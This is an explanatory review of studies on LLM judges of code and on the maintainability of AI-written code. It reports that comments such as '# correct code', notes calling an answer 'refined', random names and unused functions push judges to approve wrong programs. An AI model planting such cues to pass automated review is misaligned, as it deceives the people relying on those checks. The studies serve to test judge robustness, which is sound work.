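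Testing the effect of polish would require an experiment that varies it. Researchers could put the same duplicated function in a tidy pull request and a plain one, label half the copies of each as AI-written, and count how many reviewers notice the duplication. If the theory is right, reviewers should miss it more often in the tidy version, and the AI label should reduce that difference by making them more suspicious.

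## LLM judges and cosmetic edits that leave the program unchanged

The effect of code's appearance is easier to test when the reviewer is a language model. A person who has already read a program will recognise a second version of it, but an LLM judge can grade the original and a cosmetically edited copy in separate conversations, so the first verdict can't affect the second. If the verdicts differ by more than they normally vary from run to run, the change in appearance caused the difference.

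Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this test on 2,000 short programs. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 problems from AtCoder's beginner contests, each with one correct solution and one that gave wrong answers, both written by people. They removed the original comments. Six models released in 2024 and early 2025 then read each task and program, wrote out their reasoning and decided whether the program was correct. The models had no reference solution and couldn't run the code.

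### Six edits and how they moved the verdicts

Suppose the task is to print the perimeter of a rectangle (a made-up example). A correct solution is

```python
width, height = map(int, input().split())
print(2 * (width + height))
```

The six edits would change it like this:

| Edit | What it does to the example |
|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | adds `# correct code` at the top |
| Claim of an expert author | adds `# An expert wrote this, so it always works` |
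| Claim of a beginner author | adds `# A beginner wrote this, so it may have mistakes` |
| False description | adds comments such as `# Prints the area of the rectangle` |
| Random names | turns `width` into `qLzRvXnTbKwYpFsJdHmCgUoA` and `height` into a similar string |
| Unused function | adds `def vowels(s): return sum(c in "aeiou" for c in s)`, which nothing calls |

Moon and colleagues measured accuracy separately on correct and incorrect programs. If an edit raises accuracy on correct programs and lowers it on incorrect ones, the judge is marking code as correct more often, whether or not it works. They call this a positive bias and the reverse a negative bias.

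GPT-4o's results on Python show how this works. Without edits, it was right about 84.7% of the correct programs and 63.1% of the incorrect ones. With the comment "correct code", the figures were 92.2% and 51.0%. So its approval of wrong programs rose from 36.9% to 49.0%. Because there were equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, the share of all programs it approved went from

$$\frac{84.7 + (100 - 63.1)}{2} = 60.8\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{92.2 + (100 - 51.0)}{2} = 70.6\%$$

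Its overall accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%, because the extra approvals of correct programs offset most of the added errors. A researcher who tracked only overall accuracy could easily have missed the effect.

The same calculation for four of the judges gives these changes in the share of Python programs approved, in percentage points:

| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
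|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | +10 | +10 | +17 | +30 |
| Random names | +5 | +8 | +10 | +1 |
| Claim of an expert author | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| One unused function | −6 | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| Claim of a beginner author | −7 | −4 | −9 | 0 |
| False description | −22 | −12 | −10 | −17 |

One percentage point is four of the 400 programs, so the smallest changes may be due to chance. The large changes aren't due to chance, and they look similar in the other four languages.

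The comments about expert authors also promised a correct solution, often at more length, but they had much less effect on the judges than the words "correct code". The experiment doesn't explain why.

False descriptions affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than any other edit. It rejected about 40% of the correct Python programs that had one, compared with 15% without. In an example from Moon and colleagues, the judge used the false comment to justify rejecting a correct program. The prompt asked only whether the program did its task, so the comment was not grounds for rejection, though a human reviewer would be right to object to a comment that contradicts the code, since it could mislead the next developer.

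Moon and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no more robust. False descriptions changed Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.7 for the 8B version. But the comparison slightly favors the 8B model, which approved only 12% of correct Python programs to begin with, so its approvals had almost no room to fall.

### Messier code sometimes gained approval

Replacing human-chosen names with random ones shifted verdicts towards approval in 80% of cases across all the judges and languages, the opposite of what a simple preference for clean code would predict. The researchers then varied the length of the random names, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. Compared with the original names, one-letter names made the model stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length.

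Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge took long names as a sign of sophistication. It may instead have failed to follow the logic, missed the bug and approved the program by default. GPT-4o's results fit this second explanation better, since renaming raised its approval of wrong Python programs by 7.7 points but of correct ones by only 2.6. The published examples also support it. With random names, the judge's reasoning was wrong, whereas with the "correct code" edit, the reasoning was sound but the verdict contradicted it. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, people also accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. But failing to follow the logic doesn't explain why one-letter names had the opposite effect.

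A single unused function made some judges stricter and others more lenient, with no consistent direction overall. Adding more of them to Python programs had a clearer effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs more than five times their original length. The judge may have been responding to length or to apparent complexity, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. Either way, it wasn't rewarding cleanliness as developers understand it, since Mäntylä and Lassenius found that human reviewers count code that never runs as a structural defect.

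These experiments show that judges are sensitive to appearance, but not that they prefer it to maintainability. The judges had to decide whether a program was correct, not which version would be easier to change. A judge could recognise that 24 random letters make a terrible variable name and still be right to ignore the name when judging correctness. Testing for the preference would require pairs of correct programs in which the tidier one is harder to change. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) comes closer, by comparing judges' choices with developers'.

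### Writing tests first

Moon and colleagues tried one fix, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code. The judge first read only the task and wrote at least three tests, each with an input and the expected output. It then worked through the program with those tests before giving a verdict.

| | Ordinary prompt | Tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correct programs, no edit | 79.7% | 63.8% |
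| Accuracy on incorrect programs, no edit | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Effect of "correct code" on those two figures | +8.4 / −11.7 | +8.1 / −6.7 |
| Effect of a false description | −10.8 / +13.0 | −3.3 / +3.4 |

Having the judge write tests made false descriptions much less harmful, perhaps because it had already worked out what the program should do. It helped less against "correct code". It also lowered average accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because the judge rejected more correct programs. The judge never ran the tests, so it could have rejected a correct program by mispredicting the output, either when writing the test or tracing the code.

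Judges that don't run code can also miss a small edit that breaks it. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, examined a coding model whose answers were mostly invalid Python, usually because of a stray closing bracket. A Qwen-2.5-72B judge approved 61% of the invalid answers, compared with 83% of the valid ones. Python's syntax checker catches every such error without running the program or needing tests.

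### Notes about the code instead of edits

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) is an audit that changed what the judge was told about the code without changing the code itself. It used 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge chose the better answer after reading a short note about each. One kind of note called the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second the original draft. Ten other kinds covered things like tone, length and which model had supposedly written the answer.

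The more flattering or distinctive description always went to the first answer. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, so the first answer was correct in one run and wrong in the other. If a note draws the judge to the first answer, accuracy rises in one order and falls in the other. The share of choices that go to the first answer is therefore

$$\frac{A_1 + (100 - A_2)}{2}$$

where $A_1$ is accuracy when the correct answer comes first and $A_2$ is accuracy when it comes second. An unbiased judge would score 50%. For the code-writing tasks, the two open models in the audit scored as follows:

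| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 46% |
| Refined version | 85% | 56% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 29% | 39% |

The smaller, code-specialised model almost always chose the answer described as confident in the note. When that answer was wrong, the model's accuracy was 8%. It also repeated its verdicts more consistently with this note (86% of the time) than without one (59%), so a researcher who takes consistency as a sign of reliability would have trusted this judge most when it was most biased. Qwen3-4B was less affected by the note, but it gave a usable verdict in only about half of the code-writing cases, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

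Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, without naming the version. To save money, they ran it only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy on code-writing tasks was 80% without a note, 89% with the "refined" note and 70% with the "extended and highly detailed" one. The notes contained no evidence about the code, so the rise from 80% to 89% probably reflects trust in the label rather than better judging, but they would have needed to run it with the correct answer second to be sure.

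Some of the notes also provide evidence against the idea that judges favor polish. With a note that the first answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia, GPT's accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77% to 61%. The trivia may have counted against the answer more than the formatting did. The note about length also combines two cues, because it describes the other answer as concise and to the point, which most programmers would take as praise.

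The audit shows how easily notes can sway a judge, which matters to anyone who lets a coding agent attach its own description to its work. It is weaker evidence about clean-looking code, because the code's appearance never changed. Some trust in the notes is also reasonable, because it is normally useful to know that the person running a review considers one version a corrected revision of the other.

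### Style as a source of error in other tasks

Two other studies find that style affects how models handle code, although neither tested models as judges of correctness. *The Stylistic Blind Spot*, presented at the software-engineering conference FSE in 2026, introduces a tool that rewrites coding benchmarks in different styles. The rewrites changed models' scores by between -14.92% and +7.51%, enough to alter their ranking. A comparison between two models can therefore depend partly on the benchmark's coding style.

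*Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs* asked ten models to compare the speed of two Python snippets that do the same job. In all 92 pairs, the idiomatic version, written the way experienced Python programmers usually would, was at least 5% slower. Every model scored near zero on at least one family of idioms while reporting high confidence. This is close to direct evidence that models credit conventional-looking code with a quality it lacks. But the benchmark contains only cases where the idiomatic version is slower, so a model that correctly believed idiomatic Python is usually faster would still fail. The best model scored 79%, while a rule that always chose the less conventional snippet would score 100%.

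### Current models and plausible but wrong patches

In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues tested much newer reviewers on more realistic work, using 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. The wrong patches were plausible because nearly all had passed the project's original tests and failed only a stricter set. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons and checks before answering.

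Three Claude models accepted these shares of the wrong patches:

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus rejected only 2 of 35 correct patches at every setting. Other model families made the opposite mistake more often. Gemini 4 Neon at high effort accepted 10% of the wrong patches but rejected 33% of the correct ones. (The paper's labels vary slightly: its detailed Claude results count 55 wrong patches, while its summary, which covers 12 models, counts 51 and puts Opus at high effort at 41%.)

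These acceptance rates probably make the reviewers look worse than they are. According to a later check, the original issue clearly required the behaviour in the failing test for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of the 6 and 17 of the 32. The three Claude models described the defect in 111 of the 290 reviews in which they accepted a wrong patch. Accepting the patch anyway may have been right if the issue never asked for that behaviour.

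Another reason for caution is that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the reviewers under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic and drafted the manuscript. It also judged what each issue required, and no person checked those judgments. The human authors reviewed the analysis and text, checked the patch labels, and published much of the data and code. Two of the four authors are involved with Trust My Bot, the agent software whose review step motivated the study. Readers can fairly easily verify the acceptance counts from the published reviews, but a person still needs to check the explanation that strict tests caused many of the apparent errors.

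The study made no cosmetic edits, so it can't show whether tidy code helped the incorrect patches get approved. Current models can also be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve of them reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Whether a judge approves too much code seems to depend on the model and the task rather than on a general bias toward plausible-looking code.

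### Which effects persist

*The effort halo*, an undated report by Faros AI, which sells comparisons of coding models, comes closest to repeating Moon's edits on newer judges. Its judge scored patches from 0 to 1 against a checklist of what each task required. Adding comments to patches that had failed their tests, some of which claimed that the patch was correct and complete, changed the average score by less than 0.01. Removing the original comments made just as little difference. Adding logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches lowered the score by 0.05, mostly because the additions went beyond what the task had asked for.

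So the strong effect of "correct code" doesn't appear in every judge. Newer models may have learned to ignore such claims, or the checklist may have kept the judge focused on the requirements. Faros AI doesn't name its two judge models or compare them with and without a checklist, so its results don't show which explanation is right. The company also uses this judge in its product, so it benefits from showing that the judge is hard to fool.

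LLM judges may still be somewhat sensitive to style. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with one coding harness (the software that gives a model its files and tools) and 0.47 with another. Faros AI attributes the gap to the code's overall structure, such as how it divides up the logic and which abstractions it uses. It inferred this by ruling out comments, logging and error handling, and didn't test structure directly. A harness also affects which files a model reads and how close it gets to a working fix, so some of the 0.21 gap may reflect real differences in quality.

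Labels such as "refined" still swayed the judges in the 2026 audit, though two of those judges were very small models. Neither that audit nor Faros AI repeated the test with random variable names, so it is unclear whether the strongest current judges still approve wrong programs more often when the names are meaningless.

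## Where LLM judges and developers disagree about good code

In the cosmetic-edit tests, the judges assessed whether a program was correct. People also use judges to choose the better of two answers that might both work, which requires a standard for good code beyond correctness. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* uses a method called TRACE to compare the preferences of 13 judges with those of developers choosing code for their own tasks. The judges gave less weight than developers to clear code in two settings, and more weight to explanations in a third.

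### How TRACE works

The researchers started with about 500 pairs of AI-written answers in each of three settings. A developer had already picked one answer from each pair.

- **Completion:** the developer's editor offers two ways to fill in the code at the cursor.
- **Editing:** the developer highlights some code, describes a change and gets two edited versions.
- **Chat:** the developer types a request on a public comparison site and gets two replies.

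Each judge then saw the same context and chose between the same two answers. Seven were general models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were trained specifically for judging, and two were reward models.

To list the ways in which the answers differed, the researchers had GPT-4o describe differences between sample pairs and asked three engineers to explain their own preferences on 30 pairs per setting. A language model merged the descriptions and explanations into ten criteria for each setting. One criterion for completions, "explicitness and clarity", favors `user_count = len(users)` over `uc = len(u)`.

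GPT-5.1 compared the two answers in every pair on every criterion. It gave a score of 1 if the second answer did better, −1 if the first did, and 0 for a tie. The researchers also recorded 0 if the result depended on which answer came first. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each criterion affects the chance of choosing the second answer. In outline, the model is

$$P(\text{second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 s_1+\beta_2 s_2+\dots+\beta_{10}s_{10})}}$$

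where $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the pair's scores on the ten criteria. The researchers fitted one model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's choices. If the $\beta$ for clarity is lower for a judge than for the developers, the judge gives clarity less weight.

DeepSeek-R1's coefficient for clarity in editing was 0.53 below the developers'. If the developers' coefficient were 0.40 (an invented figure), DeepSeek-R1's would be −0.13. Given two edits that differed only in clarity, developers would then choose the clearer one 60% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 would choose it 47% of the time.

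The scores on the criteria come from GPT-5.1, so "clarity" here means what the model rates as clear. Its scores were consistent across two runs (a correlation of 0.91), but that doesn't show that developers would give the same scores.

### How often judges agreed with developers

The best judges agreed with developers 68% of the time on completions, 56% on edits and 67% on chat replies, which is 6 to 18 percentage points better than guessing. Each judge evaluated every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and these figures include only the pairs for which it gave the same verdict both times. Some judges often gave a different verdict the second time.

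In this table, the first number is a judge's agreement with developers when its verdict was stable. The number in brackets is the share of pairs with a stable verdict, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% (82%) | 54% (72%) | 65% (81%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 62% (83%) | 54% (77%) | 66% (88%) |
| Skywork Critic, trained for judging | 63% (77%) | 56% (57%) | 62% (83%) |
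| Atla Selene 1, trained for judging | 62% (74%) | 54% (56%) | 67% (36%) |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, a reward model | 61% (100%) | 46% (100%) | 53% (100%) |

Atla Selene 1 had the highest agreement on chat, but it chose the same answer in both orders for only 36 of every 100 pairs, and agreed with the developer on 24 of those. A judge that flipped a coin each time would do about as well, choosing the same answer twice for 50 pairs and agreeing with the developer on 25. Reward models score each answer separately, so the order can't affect them, but the one tested was close to guessing on edits and chat.

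A team that shows a judge each pair only once can't tell which verdicts depend on the order of the two samples. It can solve this by running both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie, but that doubles the number of judgments and leaves many pairs undecided.

The researchers also asked three more engineers to judge 30 pairs in each setting. The engineers' majority choice matched the original developer's on 25 completions, 20 edits and 21 chat replies. According to the paper, they matched the developer 12 to 23 percentage points more often than the best LLM judge did. The true lead is very uncertain, because 20 matches out of 30 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 49% to 81%.

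The comparison also favors the engineers because it counts a judge's unstable verdicts as errors, while each engineer saw a pair only once and had no chance to give inconsistent verdicts. If unstable verdicts are excluded, the engineers' lead over the best judge shrinks to 15 points on completions, 11 on edits and 3 on chat. Excluding them slightly favors the judges, since the excluded pairs are probably the harder ones.

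A majority vote of three engineers also cancels out some individual mistakes. If their errors were independent, each engineer would need to be right only about 64% of the time for the majority to be right 70% of the time. So for chat, there is little evidence that one engineer would predict a developer's choice better than a good LLM judge. The evidence that people do better than LLM judges is strongest for completions.

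### Too little weight on clarity, too much on explanation

When the researchers pooled the judges, eight criteria showed a significant gap between judges and developers. Judges gave clarity less weight than developers did in both completion and editing. In completion, they also gave more weight to whether the code's logic matched the task. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the developer's problem.

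In one published completion example, the task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than on that day. One answer set the first day's count with `span[0] = 1` and started its loop on the second day. The other handled every day in the loop. The developer chose the first answer, while five of the eight judges with a stable verdict chose the second. The majority's choice is defensible because `span[0] = 1` would crash if the list of prices were empty.

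The gaps in completion and editing go against the suspicion that LLM judges are more easily impressed by polish than developers are. In editing, developers gave more weight than the judges did to marks of surface cleanliness, such as comments and descriptive names. The researchers' example of clear code has the comment `# Count active users` and the name `active_users`, while the unclear version just has `a`. In another published example, a developer chose the edit with more comments and less error handling, and the judge chose the other edit.

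The chat results better fit the suspicion that LLM judges reward clean-looking code over maintainable code. Judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. But the text around the code in a chat reply never enters the project, so this is partly a preference about how an answer is presented.

The chat result is also less likely to come from noise. If a judge's choices are partly random, all its coefficients move toward zero, so it will seem to undervalue anything developers like, including clarity. But randomness can't explain why a judge would favor the long explanations that developers dislike.

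Among individual judges, Skywork Critic gave clarity much more weight than developers did in editing, and it overweighted modularity in both editing and chat. Modularity is the criterion closest to a preference for abstraction layers, so this judge comes closer to the suspected bias toward clean-looking code. However, the paper lists 35 significant gaps between individual judges and developers out of a possible 390 (13 judges and 30 criteria), and about 20 would appear significant by chance even if no judge differed from developers. The pooled results are therefore more reliable than any single judge's.

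The researchers tried to correct the judges by adding the criteria to the prompt, but this didn't consistently improve agreement with developers. For Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging, it raised the share of edits without a usable, stable verdict from 50% to 77%.

### What a developer's choice measures

A developer who picks a completion is deciding what to put in the file now, and nobody recorded whether the chosen code was easier to change a month later. TRACE can therefore show that judges and developers have different preferences, but not which preferences lead to maintainable code. Developers may have preferred commented edits because those were quicker to check, and short explanations because those were quicker to read. The judges' extra attention to logic might save more work in the long run.

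The instructions to the judges didn't mention later changes either. Those for completions and chat listed factors to consider, such as relevance, accuracy and style, while those for edits didn't name any qualities.

Most of the pairs also had little room for differences in design. Two completions typically differed by about five lines and two edits by about nine, which is too little to compare, for example, a design with one class to a design with five. The chat replies were longer, but the person reading them may not have had a project to use them in.

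In the completion data, the researchers kept only cases in which the developer took the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without reading the other. This makes it more likely that the developer compared the two, but it excludes cases in which the developer compared them and preferred the first.

### Language models and expert ratings of maintainability

Another approach is to compare language models with experts who rated maintainability directly. The main resource is the collection of Java ratings that Borg and colleagues used to test automatic measures. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020) built it, as they describe in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, by asking experts how far they agreed with five statements about each file: that it was easy to read, its meaning was clear, it was complex, it should be split up, and it was maintainable overall.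 The full collection covers 519 files, including some from commercial projects.

Experts' overall ratings depended most on whether they found the code understandable. The ratings are only estimates of later maintenance effort, but Schnappinger and colleagues used older releases of some projects so that others could compare the estimates with the actual effort.

Dillmann, Siebert and Trendowicz (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for assessing code maintainability*, tested whether language models find maintainable code more predictable. The idea is that a model trained on a great deal of code has learned what good code normally looks like, so badly written code should surprise it. They measured surprise with cross-entropy:

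$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The $t_i$ are tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The cross-entropy is 0.69 if the model assigns every token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it assigns every token a probability of one in ten. The researchers removed comments and blank lines, then ran ten small or early models on 304 files.

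At first, files that were more surprising to the models got better ratings from experts, the reverse of what the idea predicts. For one typical model, an increase of one standard deviation in surprise (on a log scale) multiplied the odds of a top maintainability rating by about 3.2. After the researchers accounted for the number of lines, the same increase multiplied the odds by about 0.45, so among files of the same length, experts tended to rate the more surprising ones as less maintainable.

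Length probably caused the reversal. In a short file, a model has little earlier code to use as context, so each token is harder to predict, and experts like short files. The number of lines predicted the ratings better than surprise did, and adding surprise to the line count did not significantly improve the prediction. One of the ten models gave opposite results to the rest, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

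This is some evidence that experts consider unfamiliar-looking code harder to maintain, but it is a weak basis for grading code. The models were also much weaker than current ones and were not prompted to judge the code. A current LLM judge that reads a file and explains its rating might do much better or worse.

Simple methods can imitate the experts fairly well. Schnappinger (2022) trained several models on the text of files that experts had rated. Support vector machines, an older method that separates examples into classes, beat the language models BERT, RoBERTa and CodeBERT by a large margin and were as accurate as an average human analyst on a two-way classification. Support vector machines have no way of working out what a program does, so matching the experts doesn't require much understanding of the code. None of these studies compared a model's ratings with how long later changes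 took.

### How a pooled rating can flatter a judge

Studies that compare an LLM judge with people usually combine several people's ratings into one label, often the median. This can make the judge look better than the people, because the median is less affected by individual quirks than a single person's rating and so is easier to match. Suppose three raters give one function 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and give another 3, 4 and 5. A judge that gives them 3 and 4 matches both medians, although no two raters gave either function the same score. A researcher who compares the judge's agreement with the median against the raters' agreement with each other would find much higher agreement for the judge.

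*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gave people the same easier target by comparing each rater's ratings with the median of the others'. One of its three datasets has readability ratings by nine computer science students for 124 pieces of Java code. That dataset comes from *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a large test of ten language models in which Mistral Large was the best commercial model.

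The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Comparison on readability | α |
|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.23 |
| Mistral Large with the median of all nine students | 0.28 |
| One student with the median of the other eight | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, the model appears slightly better than a student. In the third it appears worse, though with only 124 pieces of code the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 isn't statistically significant. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better, scoring between 0.17 and 0.19, all significantly below 0.40.

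Two systems that combine several verdicts from a smaller model did much better on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46. Combining verdicts may average out errors, which is also why the median of several people's ratings is more reliable than one person's. But the two systems had no consistent advantage on the other two datasets, which cover code summaries and descriptions of changes.

Looking only at cases where people disagree is also misleading. Raters whose disagreement got a case into the group are bound to agree poorly on it, so almost any outsider will look better than they do. On the most disputed summaries of Java code, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.43 higher than a held-out person's. But when He et al. put a person in the judge's place and used only the remaining raters' disagreement to select the disputed summaries, that person led by 0.48.

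The results also depend on the measure. The researchers devised a second score, on which a random scorer gets 0 and a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other gets 1. It gives more weight to items that people agree on. On readability, Opus 4.8 gets 0.85 and GPT-5.5 gets 0.88, though their α values are only 0.18 and 0.17. The students disagreed so much about readability that a random scorer was nearly as close to them as they were to each other, so a high score is easy to get and the ranking of judges means little.

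The first problem affects expert ratings of maintainability less. Schnappinger and colleagues compared individual experts with an expert consensus, and Borg and colleagues tested automatic measures against the same consensus. A simple line count matched the consensus better than the average expert did, even though the experts' own ratings had helped form it. An LLM judge that beats a single expert on those files would therefore also need to beat the line count to show that it does more than penalize long files.

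## What happens when AI-written code has to be changed later

Maintainers, developers and LLM judges can only predict how easy AI-written code will be to change, so researchers have begun to test this by having agents or people change it. In some studies, agents keep building on their own code, and they run into problems. In one study, people take over code that strangers wrote with or without AI help, and there is no clear difference in how they do with the two kinds of code.

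### Up to twenty rounds on one project

Chen and colleagues built SWE-CI from 100 stretches of history in 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project. The goal is to pass the tests from the version its developers had reached an average of 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) later.

Two agents, normally running on the same model, work for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the "architect" reads the failing tests and the code, then writes up to five requirements that describe what the program should do. The "programmer" edits the code to meet them, and the benchmark runs the tests. The next round starts from the edited code.

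The score after each round depends on $n$, the number of tests the code passes. If the project passed $n_0$ tests at the start and the human developers' version passes $n_*$, progress is

$$a = \begin{cases}\dfrac{n-n_0}{n_*-n_0} & \text{if } n \ge n_0\\[2ex] \dfrac{n-n_0}{n_0} & \text{if } n < n_0\end{cases}$$

Suppose a project starts with 80 passing tests and the human version passes 100. An agent that gets to 92 has progress of 0.6, and one that breaks the code so that only 60 pass has −0.25. EvoScore is a weighted average of progress over all $N$ rounds:

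$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, every round counts equally. When it is 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before, so three rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8. Here are two invented agents:

| | Progress in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
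| Improving agent | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The last figure is (2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.9) / 14. Chen and colleagues give later rounds more weight because maintainable code should still be easy to change after many edits, while an agent's shortcuts should make later changes harder.

That is a reasonable idea, but EvoScore measures it only indirectly. The improving agent may have written cleaner code in round 1, or it may have started slowly and been better at fixing its own mistakes. The goal also stays the same, so later rounds mostly finish one large job, whereas a shop that changes its discount rules is asking for something new. An agent that passes every test in the first round scores a perfect 1 at any value of $\gamma$, even though nobody has had to change its code.

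The benchmark covered 20 models from eight companies. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and those released in 2026 made the largest gains. Anthropic's Claude Opus models led throughout. Most models still completed fewer than half the tasks, and most of their progress came in the first four rounds.

Models often broke code that had been working. Most of them got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a previously passing test to fail, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. The failure rate in any single round is lower than these figures suggest, since a model that breaks something in 7% of rounds will get through 20 rounds without breaking anything only about a quarter of the time. The instructions also barred the programmer agent from running tests, so it couldn't catch its mistakes before handing in the code. A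 developer with ordinary tools would catch many of them.

### Good Pylint scores, poor index scores

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' code with human developers' code on tasks the models solved. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the humans more often than they lost on Pylint, but all 20 lost more often than they won on the Maintainability Index. The researchers conclude that AI code tends to be superficially clean but intrinsically complex, while human code is simpler and more elegant.

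This is close to the suspicion behind the question about clean-looking code, but the two scores give it only limited support. Pylint is a fair measure of surface cleanliness, but the Maintainability Index is a poor measure of complexity because it mostly reflects size. Counting wins hides the margins, since a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of twenty. The 20 losses out of 20 are also weaker evidence than they look, because every model was compared with the same human code.

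All 20 models changed fewer lines than the humans did, which counts against the objection that the models scored worse on the index simply because they wrote more code. If most of those lines were additions, the models' files should have been shorter, and their index scores should have been better. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their view that the humans used their extra lines to add abstraction and modularity, which the models didn't do.

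They may be right, but the same pattern could arise even if the logic were equally complex. Suppose a developer splits a 400-line file into two files of 200 lines. Hundreds of lines show up as changed, and each new file scores about 15 points higher than the old one before rescaling, although the program does the same thing as before. If the comparison averages the index over files, splitting files would give the humans both more changed lines and a better index. That advantage may matter little, since short files didn't save time in the web systems Sjøberg and colleagues studied.

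The human developers and the programmer agent also had different tasks. The developers spent months on their projects and did whatever seemed useful, including work the benchmark doesn't test. The agent was told to make only necessary changes and not to "expand the scope" or "over-develop". An agent that follows those instructions will change fewer lines and leave the structure alone. The small changes therefore reflect the prompt as much as the models' habits, and a prompt that asked for refactoring might give a different result.

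The contrast shows that models do better on a style checker than on a formula that rewards short files, but not that the code was harder to change. The researchers could test that with the data they have by checking whether projects with a low index in one round had more failures in the next.

### New developers take over the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the effort needed to change code later. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited volunteers in late 2024. Of the 151 people who completed a task, 95% were professional developers. Markus Borg also led the comparison of maintainability measures in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*.

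The program was RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,000 lines that the researchers had deliberately written rather badly. In the first phase, participants added a filter for how long a recipe takes to make. Thirty-nine solutions came from people using AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 from people working without AI. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for the cost per serving. None of them were allowed to use AI. The instructions in both phases said the code should be "easy to read and maintain".

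Using AI went along with a 30.7% shorter median time in the first phase. In the second phase the two groups did not differ significantly on anything the researchers measured:

| Second developer's result | Building on AI-assisted code | Building on unassisted code | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | δ = −0.08 | 0.56 |
| Code Health, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | d = 0.28 | 0.24 |
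| Median share of lines that tests cover | 70% | 70% | δ = 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | d = −0.21 | 0.37 |

Individual times varied so much that the 37-minute gap is small by comparison. A δ of −0.08 means that a randomly chosen developer working with AI-assisted code would be faster than a randomly chosen developer from the other group about 54% of the time. Both $d$ values, which measure the difference between two averages in standard deviations, are small.

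The solutions did differ in detail. RecipeFinder's search function contained several blocks of nested code, which 72% of the AI-assisted solutions cleaned up, compared with 46% of the others. The AI-assisted solutions also triggered fewer complexity warnings from PMD. But 23% of them introduced duplicated code, compared with 11% of the others, and more of them added comments (79% against 54%). The researchers suggest that AI assistants may reduce complexity while adding stylistic clutter, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues concluded. However, the clutter came mainly from a few people who generated thousands of lines, and the typical solution in each group had a similar number of style warnings.

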